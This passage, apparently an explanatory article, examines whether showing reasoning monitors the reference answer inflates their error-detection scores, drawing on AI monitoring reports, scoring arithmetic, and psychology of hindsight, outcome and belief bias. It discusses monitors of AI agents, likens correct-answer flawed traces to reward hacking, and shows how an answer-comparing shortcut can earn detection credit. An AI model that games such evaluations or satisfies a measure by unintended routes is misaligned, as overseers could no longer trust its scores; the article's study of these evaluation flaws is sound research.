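# Does showing monitors the correct answer inflate error detection? Outcome knowledge in audits of reasoning

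## What a reasoning audit measures, and where the reference answer enters

A reasoning audit is a step-by-step check of the working behind an answer. In audits of AI systems, a language model solves a problem and writes out its solution in numbered steps, called the trace. A monitor, either a person or a second language model, reads the trace and reports the first false step, or that there is none. Researchers score the monitor by comparing its reports with experts' labels for the same traces.

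Most of the problems in such tests come from benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that have an answer key. Whoever runs the test therefore has a reference answer, the one the benchmark treats as correct, and can show it to the monitor or withhold it. If a monitor scores higher when it sees the reference answer, it may have checked the argument better, or it may have noticed that the argument's final answer differs from the reference.

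The distinction matters because developers now use monitors of this kind to supervise AI systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposed automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and flag suspicious cases for blocking or closer review. It presented these monitors as one imperfect layer of safety among several. By December 2026 it was common to use language models to monitor AI agents, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

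Much of that monitoring is meant to detect misconduct, which is more serious than a slip in a physics derivation, but UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also lists mistakes among the things overseers may need to detect. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) give another reason to study ordinary errors in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a preprint that tests monitors with and without the answer on 237 physics traces. A trace that reaches the right answer through a bad step resembles reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of success by a route its designers did not intend. In both cases, a faulty process produces output that looks acceptable. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance is only structural, since nobody had optimised the mistakes in their traces to escape a monitor.

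An audit also tests only the written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues caution that a chain of thought is an incomplete record of what the model computes, so a sound trace does not prove the model reached its answer that way.

### One problem, three traces

In an invented school problem, a tram starts from rest, accelerates at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds, and then holds its speed for 5 seconds. How far does it travel in total? Here are three possible traces.

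| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The tram starts at 0 m/s and accelerates at 3 m/s² for 4 s | Same as A | Same as A |
| 2 | Speed after 4 s: 3 × 4 = 12 m/s | Same as A | Same as A |
| 3 | Distance while accelerating: ½ × 3 × 4² = 24 m | Distance while accelerating: 3 × 4² = 48 m | Distance while accelerating: 3 × 4² = 48 m |
| 4 | The tram then holds 12 m/s for 5 s | Same as A | The tram then holds 12 m/s for 3 s |
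| 5 | Distance at steady speed: 12 × 5 = 60 m | Same as A | Distance at steady speed: 12 × 3 = 36 m |
| 6 | Total: 24 + 60 = 84 m | Total: 48 + 60 = 108 m | Total: 48 + 36 = 84 m |

Trace A is correct throughout. Trace B lacks the factor of one half in step 3, so its answer is 24 m too high. In Trace C, the same mistake is followed by a misreading of 5 seconds as 3, which happens to cancel the 24 m error exactly.

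Traces B and C are identical up to and including step 3, where the first false statement occurs. A monitor that checks the physics line by line has the same grounds for rejecting step 3 in both. Telling the monitor that the correct answer is 84 m gives it a strong reason to suspect trace B but no reason to suspect trace C.

Errors also cancel this way in real traces. Yeadon and colleagues describe one from theoretical physics in which the same wrong factor, always either plus or minus one, entered both halves of a derivation and squared to one in the final expression.

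### What counts as the first false step

Researchers do not all define the target the same way. Yeadon and colleagues define it as the earliest step that makes a false statement about the question, the physics or mathematics, or what the trace said earlier. The step counts even if the model later corrects the mistake or never relies on it. Skipping a derivation is not in itself an error. Neither is abandoning an approach, though any false claim made while trying the approach still counts.

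*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts marked the errors, uses a different rule. It counts a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. The two rules could therefore give different verdicts on the same trace, so a monitor's score depends partly on which rule its examiners chose.

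Both groups ask for the first error only, and trace B makes the reason easy to see. Its last step adds 48 and 60 correctly, but 48 is a false distance. Is step 6 an error too? Zheng and colleagues regard the status of such steps as debatable, and looking for the earliest error avoids the dispute. It also spares annotators from having to decide which of several mistakes did most to produce the final answer, a judgement that Yeadon and colleagues considered less reliable. (Work on failed agent runs does need that judgement. Its target is the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success.)

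### Right answers, wrong answers and the reasoning behind them

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning can contain a false step or not. That makes four combinations.

| | No false step | At least one false step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right answer** | Clean trace (trace A) | Correct-answer flawed trace (trace C) |
| **Wrong answer** | Rare: for example, a faulty key or an ambiguous question | Wrong-answer trace (trace B) |

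Traces in the top right cell pass a check of the answer but fail a check of the argument. Yeadon and colleagues call these traces "critical". Zheng and colleagues' annotators found some in all four of the public problem collections they used, including one of grade-school arithmetic problems.

The bottom left cell holds responses in which every step is true but the answer is marked wrong. This can happen when the reference answer is itself wrong, or when the question has more than one defensible answer. Yeadon and colleagues found a question on metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose one million would lose the mark even if its reasoning were sound. They removed the question from their study.

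Zheng and colleagues also discarded any solution with a wrong final answer in which the annotators found no error. There were few of these, under 1%, and removing them was a sensible way to keep out doubtful labels. But it also means that every remaining wrong-answer trace contains a marked error, so a monitor that identifies the answer as wrong can flag the trace with no risk of a false alarm.

### Scoring a monitor

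Detection means reporting that a trace contains an error somewhere, which is called flagging the trace. Localization means naming the step that contains the error. The two need separate scores because a monitor can flag a trace for the wrong reason.

Two fractions describe detection. Sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of clean traces that it passes. Either one is easy to push to its maximum alone, by flagging everything or by flagging nothing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

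balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

A value of 0.5 is chance level. Yeadon and colleagues measure localization as the share of all flawed traces in which the monitor raised a flag and correctly named the first false step. A missed error and a misplaced flag both count as failures.

An invented set of 100 traces illustrates how these scores behave. Sixty are clean, 30 contain a false step and reach a wrong answer, and 10 are flawed but reach the correct answer. The first monitor reads the arguments without access to the key. It flags 28 of the 40 flawed traces, names the right step in 18 of them, and wrongly flags 12 clean traces. The second monitor passes everything. The third is a three-line program that compares the final answer with the key and flags any mismatch.

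| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the argument | 28/40 = 0.70 | 48/60 = 0.80 | 0.75 | 18/40 = 0.45 |
| Passes everything | 0/40 = 0 | 60/60 = 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Compares answers | 30/40 = 0.75 | 60/60 = 1.00 | 0.875 | 0 |

A monitor that passed every trace would be right on 60 out of 100, so a plain percentage is misleading and balanced accuracy is the better summary. The last row is more troubling because the comparison program clearly outperforms the monitor that read the traces, without processing any of the reasoning. It misses all 10 flawed traces that reach the correct answer, but these are too small a part of the total to lower the average much.

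A language model with the reference answer in its prompt can both read the argument and compare the argument's answer with the reference. Balanced accuracy combines the effects of both into one number, so an evaluator cannot tell from it how much each contributed.

It is harder to score well on other metrics by comparison alone. Zheng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed traces, where the monitor must name the right step, and accuracy on clean ones. They call this an F1 score, although the usual F1 combines precision and recall. The reading monitor above would score about 0.58, from accuracies of 0.45 and 0.80, and the comparison program would score zero because it never names a step.

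Requiring the monitor to name the wrong step still does not show how it found that step. In trace B, a monitor that knows the answer is 84 m can work out that the total is 24 m too high and look for a step that would explain the difference. Changing 48 to 24 in step 3 corrects the total, but so does changing 60 to 36 in step 5, and only checking the physics can show which step is wrong. A monitor that picks one of them because the total is wrong, rather than because it checked the step and found it false, is reasoning backward, and it will sometimes pick the right step.

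### Where the reference answer comes from

The test problems in this research come with answer keys, which can affect a benchmark before any monitor runs. To build *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues first had a language model compare each final answer with the reference, so that they could sample right and wrong answers in equal numbers. They then recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training, who hesitated over competition problems when they were unsure of the correct approach. To speed up the labeling and improve its quality, the researchers gave the annotators the reference solutions and answers, but explicitly told them to still verify the model's solution step by step.

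*ProcessBench* used reference answers to help build and label its test, but its prompt does not show them to the monitor. The prompt, which *Step-KTO* (2025) reproduces, contains the problem and the numbered solution, with a request for the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. The monitor therefore works in an answer-blind condition.

Putting the reference answer in the monitor's prompt is a separate decision, and an easy one to make because the information is stored with the traces. A sample *ProcessBench* record contains the problem, the steps, the error label and a field indicating whether the final answer is correct. If a monitor is being tested on how well it checks reasoning, showing it the reference answer or that field is outcome leakage. Even telling the monitor only that "this solution is wrong" leaks the outcome, because it reveals that there is an error to find.

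Debugging also supplies the same information, because people usually start debugging after something has gone wrong. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), a paper on training models for mathematics, includes a prompt that begins with a description of a mistake, followed by an instruction to find the earliest step responsible for it. The chosen step must itself contain a logical or calculation error, and the model must verify this carefully, but the existence of a mistake is still a premise of the task. Such a prompt can be well suited to repairing a known failure, but it doesn't measure whether the model would have noticed the failure unaided.

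Live monitoring often lacks a reference answer, because people tend to give an AI system a task when they do not already have the result. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by the US standards institute NIST, which found that reliable ground truth is often unavailable at scale in live operation. The model's own final answer may also be missing, since a monitor meant to prevent harm may have to interrupt a model before it reaches a conclusion or acts on one, as Yeadon and colleagues point out. *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (NDTV Profit) describes a monitoring system in which, in some settings, a reviewer model examines an agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, when the task may still be under way.

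## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and belief bias in reviewers

Psychologists studied how knowing a result affects reviewers long before language models were used to check reasoning traces. They describe three separate effects, each of which could change what a reviewer reports after seeing the answer.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision lower because it had a bad result, even when the reviewer has all the information the decision maker had. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable.

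An invented case shows the difference. A hospital engineer must service a water pump either now, which would close a ward for a day, or in a month. Colleagues who read the pump's file put the chance that it will fail within the month at 5%, and she decides to wait. The file also contains a technician's argument for waiting: every pump of this type that fails within a month vibrates beforehand, this pump does not vibrate, so it will not fail within a month. The pump fails in the third week.

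Three reviewers who know about the failure now read the file. Ana estimates that a failure looked 20% likely from the file alone. Ben accepts the figure of 5% but calls the decision poor, although he would have called it sound if the pump had lasted. Carla says that the technician's conclusion does not follow from his premises. It does follow, but one of the premises is false, since this pump failed without vibrating first.

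| Effect | What the reviewer judges | Sign of the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hindsight bias (Ana) | How likely the result looked beforehand | The estimate rises for whichever result the reviewer believes occurred |
| Outcome bias (Ben) | The quality of a decision whose odds are known | The rating falls after a bad result |
| Belief bias (Carla) | Whether a conclusion follows from its premises | Acceptance depends on whether the conclusion is believable |

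Checking a trace is most like Carla's task. Ana's and Ben's mistakes matter more when people use an audit to decide, for example, whether a colleague should have caught an error or whether a system deserves trust.

### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a health care safety journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave Israeli university students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the four groups received a false report. All five groups then estimated how probable each outcome had been,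 given the passage.

In one group of English-speaking students, those without a report rated a British victory 33.8% likely and a Gurka victory 21.3% likely. Students who read that the British had won rated a British victory 57.2% likely. Students who read, falsely, that the Gurkas had won rated a Gurka victory 38.4% likely. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In every comparison, the outcome was rated more likely when it had been reported, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

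The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. Rating relevance is closer to auditing than estimating probabilities is, because a monitor told that a trace is wrong also has to decide which line matters.

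This effect may not be a bias, because someone who learns of a Gurka victory might reasonably conclude that the mountains mattered more than they had thought, as Fischhoff concedes. His other two experiments avoid this problem by asking a question with a checkable answer. In one, 80 students had to respond as they would have without knowing the outcome, and Fischhoff compared them with students who did not know it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In the other, students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had responded, and the reported outcome gained 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8, so the students were either unaware of the report's influence or unable to undo it.

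Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately combine an outcome with everything else they know about the event, so they can no longer recover their earlier view. He also suggests that they may reconstruct the story backwards from its ending, which would hide the points where events could have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of such studies, lists three replication attempts with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced the second experiment with 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) lists medical diagnosis, legal proceedings and the analysis of nuclear accidents among the areas where researchers have documented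 the bias, so the wider evidence for it does not depend on these passages. Still, the 10.8-point figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

Harley, Carlsen and Loftus (2004), in *The "Saw-It-All-Along" Effect*, also found hindsight bias in vision. Their participants watched blurred photographs of celebrities slowly sharpen and named each face as soon as they could. Afterwards they either recalled how blurred the picture had been when they named the face or predicted how blurred it would be when another person recognised it. In all three experiments participants overestimated how well a naive observer would do, and telling them to avoid the bias did not reduce it. The researchers propose that viewers find a familiar face easy to make out and attribute this ease to the picture instead of to what they already know.

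Harley and colleagues saw a consequence for malpractice suits. A radiologist who knows where a tumour later appeared may find it obvious on an earlier scan and wonder how a colleague missed it. Similarly, someone who reads a trace knowing the correct answer could overestimate how many reviewers without the answer would have caught the error. But Harley and colleagues measured bias in how people judge difficulty. Knowing what to look for may also make a person better at finding it, and their experiments don't show how much better.

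### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias can make a decision look worse indirectly, by making the bad result seem to have been more likely beforehand. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether results also affect ratings directly, by telling participants the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man either recovers or dies.

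Twenty undergraduates rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) and were reminded to judge the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven matched pairs of medical cases, the gap averaged 0.70. Participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest.

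Judging a decision by its result often makes sense. If a reviewer does not know what a physician knew, a patient's death is some evidence that the physician missed a warning sign. Baron and Hershey tried to remove this justification by giving participants all the relevant information, and a later experiment with gambles does so more convincingly than the medical cases. In it, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel decides whether he wins, so he could not have known anything else relevant. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

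In the last experiment, the more sensible decision had the worse outcome. Readers imagined a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards, twice, on behalf of both of them, with a prize of $20 each for a red card. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mix. In one version, the student tried the mystery deck, lost, switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. In another, the student won with the mystery deck, switched anyway and won again. Switching is more sensible after a loss, because a black card is evidence against the mystery deck. Yet 12 readers became less willing to let the losing student choose for them, and 3 became more willing. For the winning student, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

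Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in the first experiment whether they should consider the outcome. Seven said they should ignore it, and the eighth was unsure. Four of the eight also believed they had ignored it, but all four had given higher average ratings to the cases that ended in success.

One explanation Baron and Hershey considered for outcome bias is that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm, as a death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of surgery. They tested this by asking participants how important each argument was. The ratings shifted as predicted when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it, nor in cases about diagnostic tests. They concluded that attention explains the bias only in part.

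Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment online with 692 people and found larger effects, 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The design probably accounts for some of the increase. Baron and Hershey's participants saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, whereas Aiyer and colleagues compared separate groups. Among people who said outcomes should not matter, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations.

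Professionals show the bias in their own field too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which patients were harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe, according to a US government summary of the experiment. The cases came from a large study of malpractice claims that had relied on similar reviewers to decide whether care was poor, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

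This is mainly evidence of outcome bias. Hindsight bias may add to it, because case summaries seldom state the odds as the physician saw them, and an expert who reads of a permanent injury may also think it was easy to foresee. Physicians do not always react this strongly. In a survey about malpractice cases over specialist referrals, changing the patient's outcome hardly affected primary care physicians' views on whether to refer, while changing the patient's presentation affected them a good deal. The survey asked about one specific action, and the outcome may influence that kind of answer less than it influences a general rating of care.

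Outcome bias also affects how people judge machines. Yang and colleagues gave 75 participants a picture-recognition test with an automated aid that was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials. Participants chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct, then rated their trust in the aid. After a wrong recommendation, trust fell further when the final choice was also wrong, so trust depended on the outcome as well as on the aid's mistake.

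### Belief bias and selective scrutiny

The concept of belief bias comes from research on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people whether a conclusion followed necessarily from its premises. They varied both whether the conclusion followed and whether it was believable.

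One of their arguments has the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow. The premises establish only that some cigarettes are not addictive, so every addictive thing could still be a cigarette. Another argument has the premises that no nutritional things are inexpensive and that some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. This conclusion follows, though many people find it hard to believe.

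The share of conclusions that participants accepted, over three experiments, was as follows.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

Participants accepted seven in ten invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They were also much worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were believable. Validity raised acceptance by 18 percentage points for these arguments, compared with 46 points for arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

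Evans and colleagues explained this pattern by selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first. If they believe it, they tend to accept the argument without much checking, and if they do not, they examine the logic. A flawed trace with a correct answer would then be the most likely to go undetected, because its conclusion gives the reader no reason to start checking. A strict version of this account cannot be right, because people who never checked arguments with believable conclusions would accept valid and invalid ones equally often, and the acceptance rates are 89% for valid arguments and 71% for invalid ones.

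Evans and colleagues also considered whether people misunderstand what "necessarily" means. The premises of an invalid argument may leave its conclusion possible without proving it, and people who do not see that this is grounds for rejection could fall back on what they believe. This explains the large effect of belief on judgments of invalid arguments, but it does not easily explain the 33-point effect on valid ones, where the conclusion follows from the premises.

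*Believability and Syllogistic Reasoning* (Oakhill, Johnson-Laird and Garnham, 1989) places the bias later in the process, after people have begun to reason. In this theory, people first imagine a situation in which the premises are true. If the conclusion is also true there and seems believable, they stop. If it seems unbelievable, they look for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

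Disbelief may not improve checking at all. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, collected confidence ratings along with the verdicts and argued that a believable conclusion only makes people more willing to say "valid". On this account, people can tell valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not the conclusion is believable, and the apparent improvement in the right-hand column comes from comparing raw percentages. Other psychologists have disputed this analysis.

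The dispute matters for audits because the two accounts predict different effects of telling a monitor that a conclusion is wrong. If selective scrutiny is right, the monitor should read the argument more carefully and get better at telling sound reasoning from unsound. If Dube and colleagues are right, it should only become more willing to object, raising sensitivity but lowering specificity. A test with only flawed arguments cannot distinguish the two accounts, since extra care and extra suspicion both produce more hits.

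Participants in the syllogism experiments judged the conclusions against their own general knowledge, whereas reviewers in the audit are given an answer key.

### Reviewers who look for planted errors

*Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, a trial by Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), is the closest human counterpart to an audit in which the reviewer knows the result. Unlike the experiments above, it asked people to find mistakes in a long piece of technical reasoning. The researchers fabricated two versions of a manuscript about a randomized controlled trial, identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals assessed the manuscript.

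Each version contained five deliberate errors. Science News' *Journal bias*, a report on a conference presentation of the work, describes them as subtle mistakes that only a trained reviewer reading carefully would find.

*Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, from Global Family Doctor, reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 of five planted errors (17%) in the no-difference version and 0.41 (8%) in the positive version. The no-difference result therefore doubled the detection rate, though even those reviewers missed more than four errors in five. Reviewers also gave the methods section an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version, although the two sections were identical. They were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version for publication.

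The lower methods score is a form of outcome bias, since reviewers rated the same procedure lower after a disappointing result. The error counts fit selective scrutiny better. Reviewers hope to see positive findings, so they may have read on without much checking when the result was positive and looked for what had gone wrong when it was null.

A reviewer who has already decided to recommend publication might notice a small error and not mention it, while one who wants to reject the paper might list every fault that supports the decision. The number of errors mentioned in a written review therefore doesn't show how many the reviewer noticed.

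The comparison also lacks two controls that an audit of traces would need. No reviewers saw the manuscript with its results removed, so the trial doesn't show whether the null result made reviewers more alert, the positive one made them less alert, or both. The trial also had no error-free manuscript to measure specificity, so a general readiness to complain could explain the higher count.

A null result can be correct, and nobody told these reviewers that the finding was false. A monitor with a reference answer has much more definite information. The study is still relevant to monitors because information about the result changed how many errors experts reported in otherwise identical text. To try to prevent this, results-blind review hides the findings while reviewers judge the methods, and sequential unmasking releases such information to an examiner in stages.

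### Language models

Early tests on language models borrowed their designs from this psychological research. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. Each test consists of two prompts about a manager's decision that differ in one element meant to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, for example, one prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The researchers ran 30,000 tests and found each of the 30 biases in at least some models.

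That survey is now dated because developers have replaced the models it covered. Its scoring also makes the size of an effect hard to interpret. The score is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance, so a change in distance from one scale point to two counts as much as a change from three to six. The hindsight test, like Fischhoff's, concerns predictability, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can find an error.

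Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, studied outcome bias in agents that write themselves lessons after each task and read them before the next. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson to abandon it. To test this, Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

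Each trial began with a scripted run in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary fault. Nakayashiki assigned the result, so it did not indicate whether the agent had chosen well. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and a single note from memory, and named the tool it would use first. The note was either the lesson or a comparison text, such as an irrelevant fact.

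Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers. After a chance failure of the better tool, they picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases if they had read the lesson from that failure. With an irrelevant note they did so in 0.4% of cases. Since the models also knew about the failure itself, Nakayashiki subtracted the change that the failure produced without the lesson:

effect of the lesson = (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

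With the matching lesson, 11.6% of choices were for the worse tool after a failure, compared with 0.1% after a success. With the irrelevant note, the percentages were 0.4% and 0.1%.

Only part of that 11.2-point effect reflects mistakes. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which made the better tool the right choice whatever had happened last time. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where the log had no such statement. In those tasks, a model could reasonably have allowed for the possibility that the better tool had developed a fault, although the lesson gave the model no new evidence of one.

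When luck went the other way and the worse tool succeeded, the lesson raised the rate of worse-tool choices by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, by contrast, participants rated a risky choice higher when it paid off. But Baron and Hershey asked participants to rate the decision, while Nakayashiki recorded what a model did next with a full log in front of it, and the evidence in that log still favoured the better tool. Nakayashiki's experiment tests outcome bias through its effect on later choices, and no model in it had to look for a false step.

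The models also differed widely. When given the lesson from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool in 39.1% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked it after a good decision, whether the decision had succeeded or failed and whether they were given the matching lesson or the irrelevant note. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". These comparisons between models were exploratory, and because every model read its own lessons, they cannot show whether a weak result came from how the model wrote the lesson or how it read it.

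The effect also depended on the lesson matching the latest result. When the same failure lesson followed a success, models chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki did not test a note that only restated the failure, so some of the effect may come from repetition.

Changing the instructions for writing lessons helped. One change told the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, and choices of the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Another gave the same instruction after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither worked for every model. Mistral Large 4's rate rose from 16.9% to 18.4% with the first change and fell only to 15.2% with the second.

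## When the answer is legitimate evidence and when it inflates a score

The agents in Nakayashiki's experiment sometimes abandoned a good tool because of a chance failure. A wrong final answer in a physics solution is better evidence than a chance failure, because it shows that something in the solution went wrong. Whether a monitor should see that evidence depends on what its score is meant to measure.

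Outcome leakage occurs when a monitor being tested on how well it checks reasoning receives information about whether the conclusion is right. Because this depends on the task as much as on the information, the same prompt can leak the outcome in one experiment and be acceptable in another.

### Three grades of leakage

In the tram problem, trace B left out a factor of one half in step 3 and reached 108 m instead of 84 m. An evaluator could leak the outcome in three ways, listed by how much of the task each gives away.

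| What the monitor learns | Example for trace B | What this gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conclusion is wrong | "This solution is wrong" | An error exists, so raising a flag is safe |
| The correct answer | "The correct answer is 84 m" | The same, after one comparison, and also that the total is 24 m too high |
| Which step is suspect | "Look at step 3" | The probable location, which leaves one step to verify |

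Knowing that a conclusion is right also gives a monitor information about whether the reasoning contains an error, but in trace C, where two mistakes cancel, it makes an error seem less likely than it is.

A worked solution reveals more than a bare answer, because the monitor can compare it with the trace line by line. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a mathematics problem, a reference solution, the reference answer and a student's numbered steps, and asks it to name the earliest step that contains an error. The paper hides the student's confidence tags from the judge. Providing the solution and answer is reasonable when the judge is labelling errors for another experiment, but it would be leakage if the judge's accuracy were quoted as a measure of how well Claude Opus 5.5 checks mathematics unaided. The auditor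 prompts in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) supply only the question and the trace, and ask for a one-word verdict.

In *Solver to System* (2026), models decide whether simulation code is valid. An accuracy score rewards a correct verdict whatever the reasoning behind it, so a second model judges the reasoning. This judge sees the valid code next to the altered code, along with a human's note on the expected symptom, which is enough to locate the fault immediately. This is not leakage, because the judge's task is to grade an explanation rather than find the fault.

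### The inflation argument

The argument that reference answers inflate monitors' scores has four premises.

1. People read the score as a measure of how well the monitor checks reasoning. Without this reading there would be nothing to inflate. "The monitor flagged 90% of flawed traces when it had the key" can be a true and useful statement, and it misleads only when someone cites it as evidence of skill at checking arguments.
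2. A wrong final answer proves that the trace contains an error somewhere, because true statements and valid inferences cannot lead to a false conclusion. Under the rule that Yeadon and colleagues use, the proof is even shorter. The step that states the answer makes a false statement, so the trace has at least one false step.
3. A monitor with the key can therefore earn credit for detection by comparing two answers, without reading any of the steps before the last.
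4. Where no reference answer is available, the monitor cannot earn that credit. Durham University, for example, does not distribute solutions with its physics exam questions, so an automated marker would have to work without them.

If all four hold, the score overstates how well the monitor will check reasoning without the answer key. This argument shows only that a monitor could take the shortcut, and that its overall detection score would look the same if it did. Experiments are needed to find out what monitors actually do. In the experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, the true answer helped monitors detect errors only in traces that ended in a wrong answer.

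### What comparing answers is worth

The credit available for comparison is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of flawed traces that end in a wrong answer. A checker that only compares answers flags exactly those traces, so its sensitivity is w. Every clean trace has a correct answer by definition, so the checker passes them all and its specificity is 1. Therefore:

balanced accuracy = (1 + w) / 2

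This assumes that the answer key is right and that every trace with a wrong answer counts as flawed. The proportion of clean traces in the set makes no difference.

Suppose 100 traces are clean and 50 are flawed. If 40 of the flawed traces end in a wrong answer, w is 0.8 and the checker scores 0.90. If only 25 do, it scores 0.75. It falls to chance level only when every flawed trace reaches the right answer. In the real set that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 83 of the 107 flawed traces ended in a wrong answer, so w is about 0.78 and the checker scores 0.888. The best of their eight monitors scored 0.844 without seeing the answer.

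A language model would probably read the reasoning as well as compare answers. Suppose that without the key, such a monitor flags 40% of flawed traces, whether or not their final answers are correct, and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.40 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.60. With the key, it flags every trace whose answer does not match and reads the rest as before. It then catches all 40 wrong-answer traces and 4 of the other 10 flawed traces, so its sensitivity rises to 44/50, or 0.88. Its specificity is still 0.80, so its balanced accuracy rises to 0.84.

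The monitor's score rises by 0.24, although it reads no better than before. It still scores below the checker that reads nothing, because reading the traces whose answers match the key finds only 4 more flawed ones and raises false alarms on 20 clean ones. Tuning this monitor to maximise balanced accuracy with the key in the prompt would therefore favour versions that read less.

### The case for using the answer

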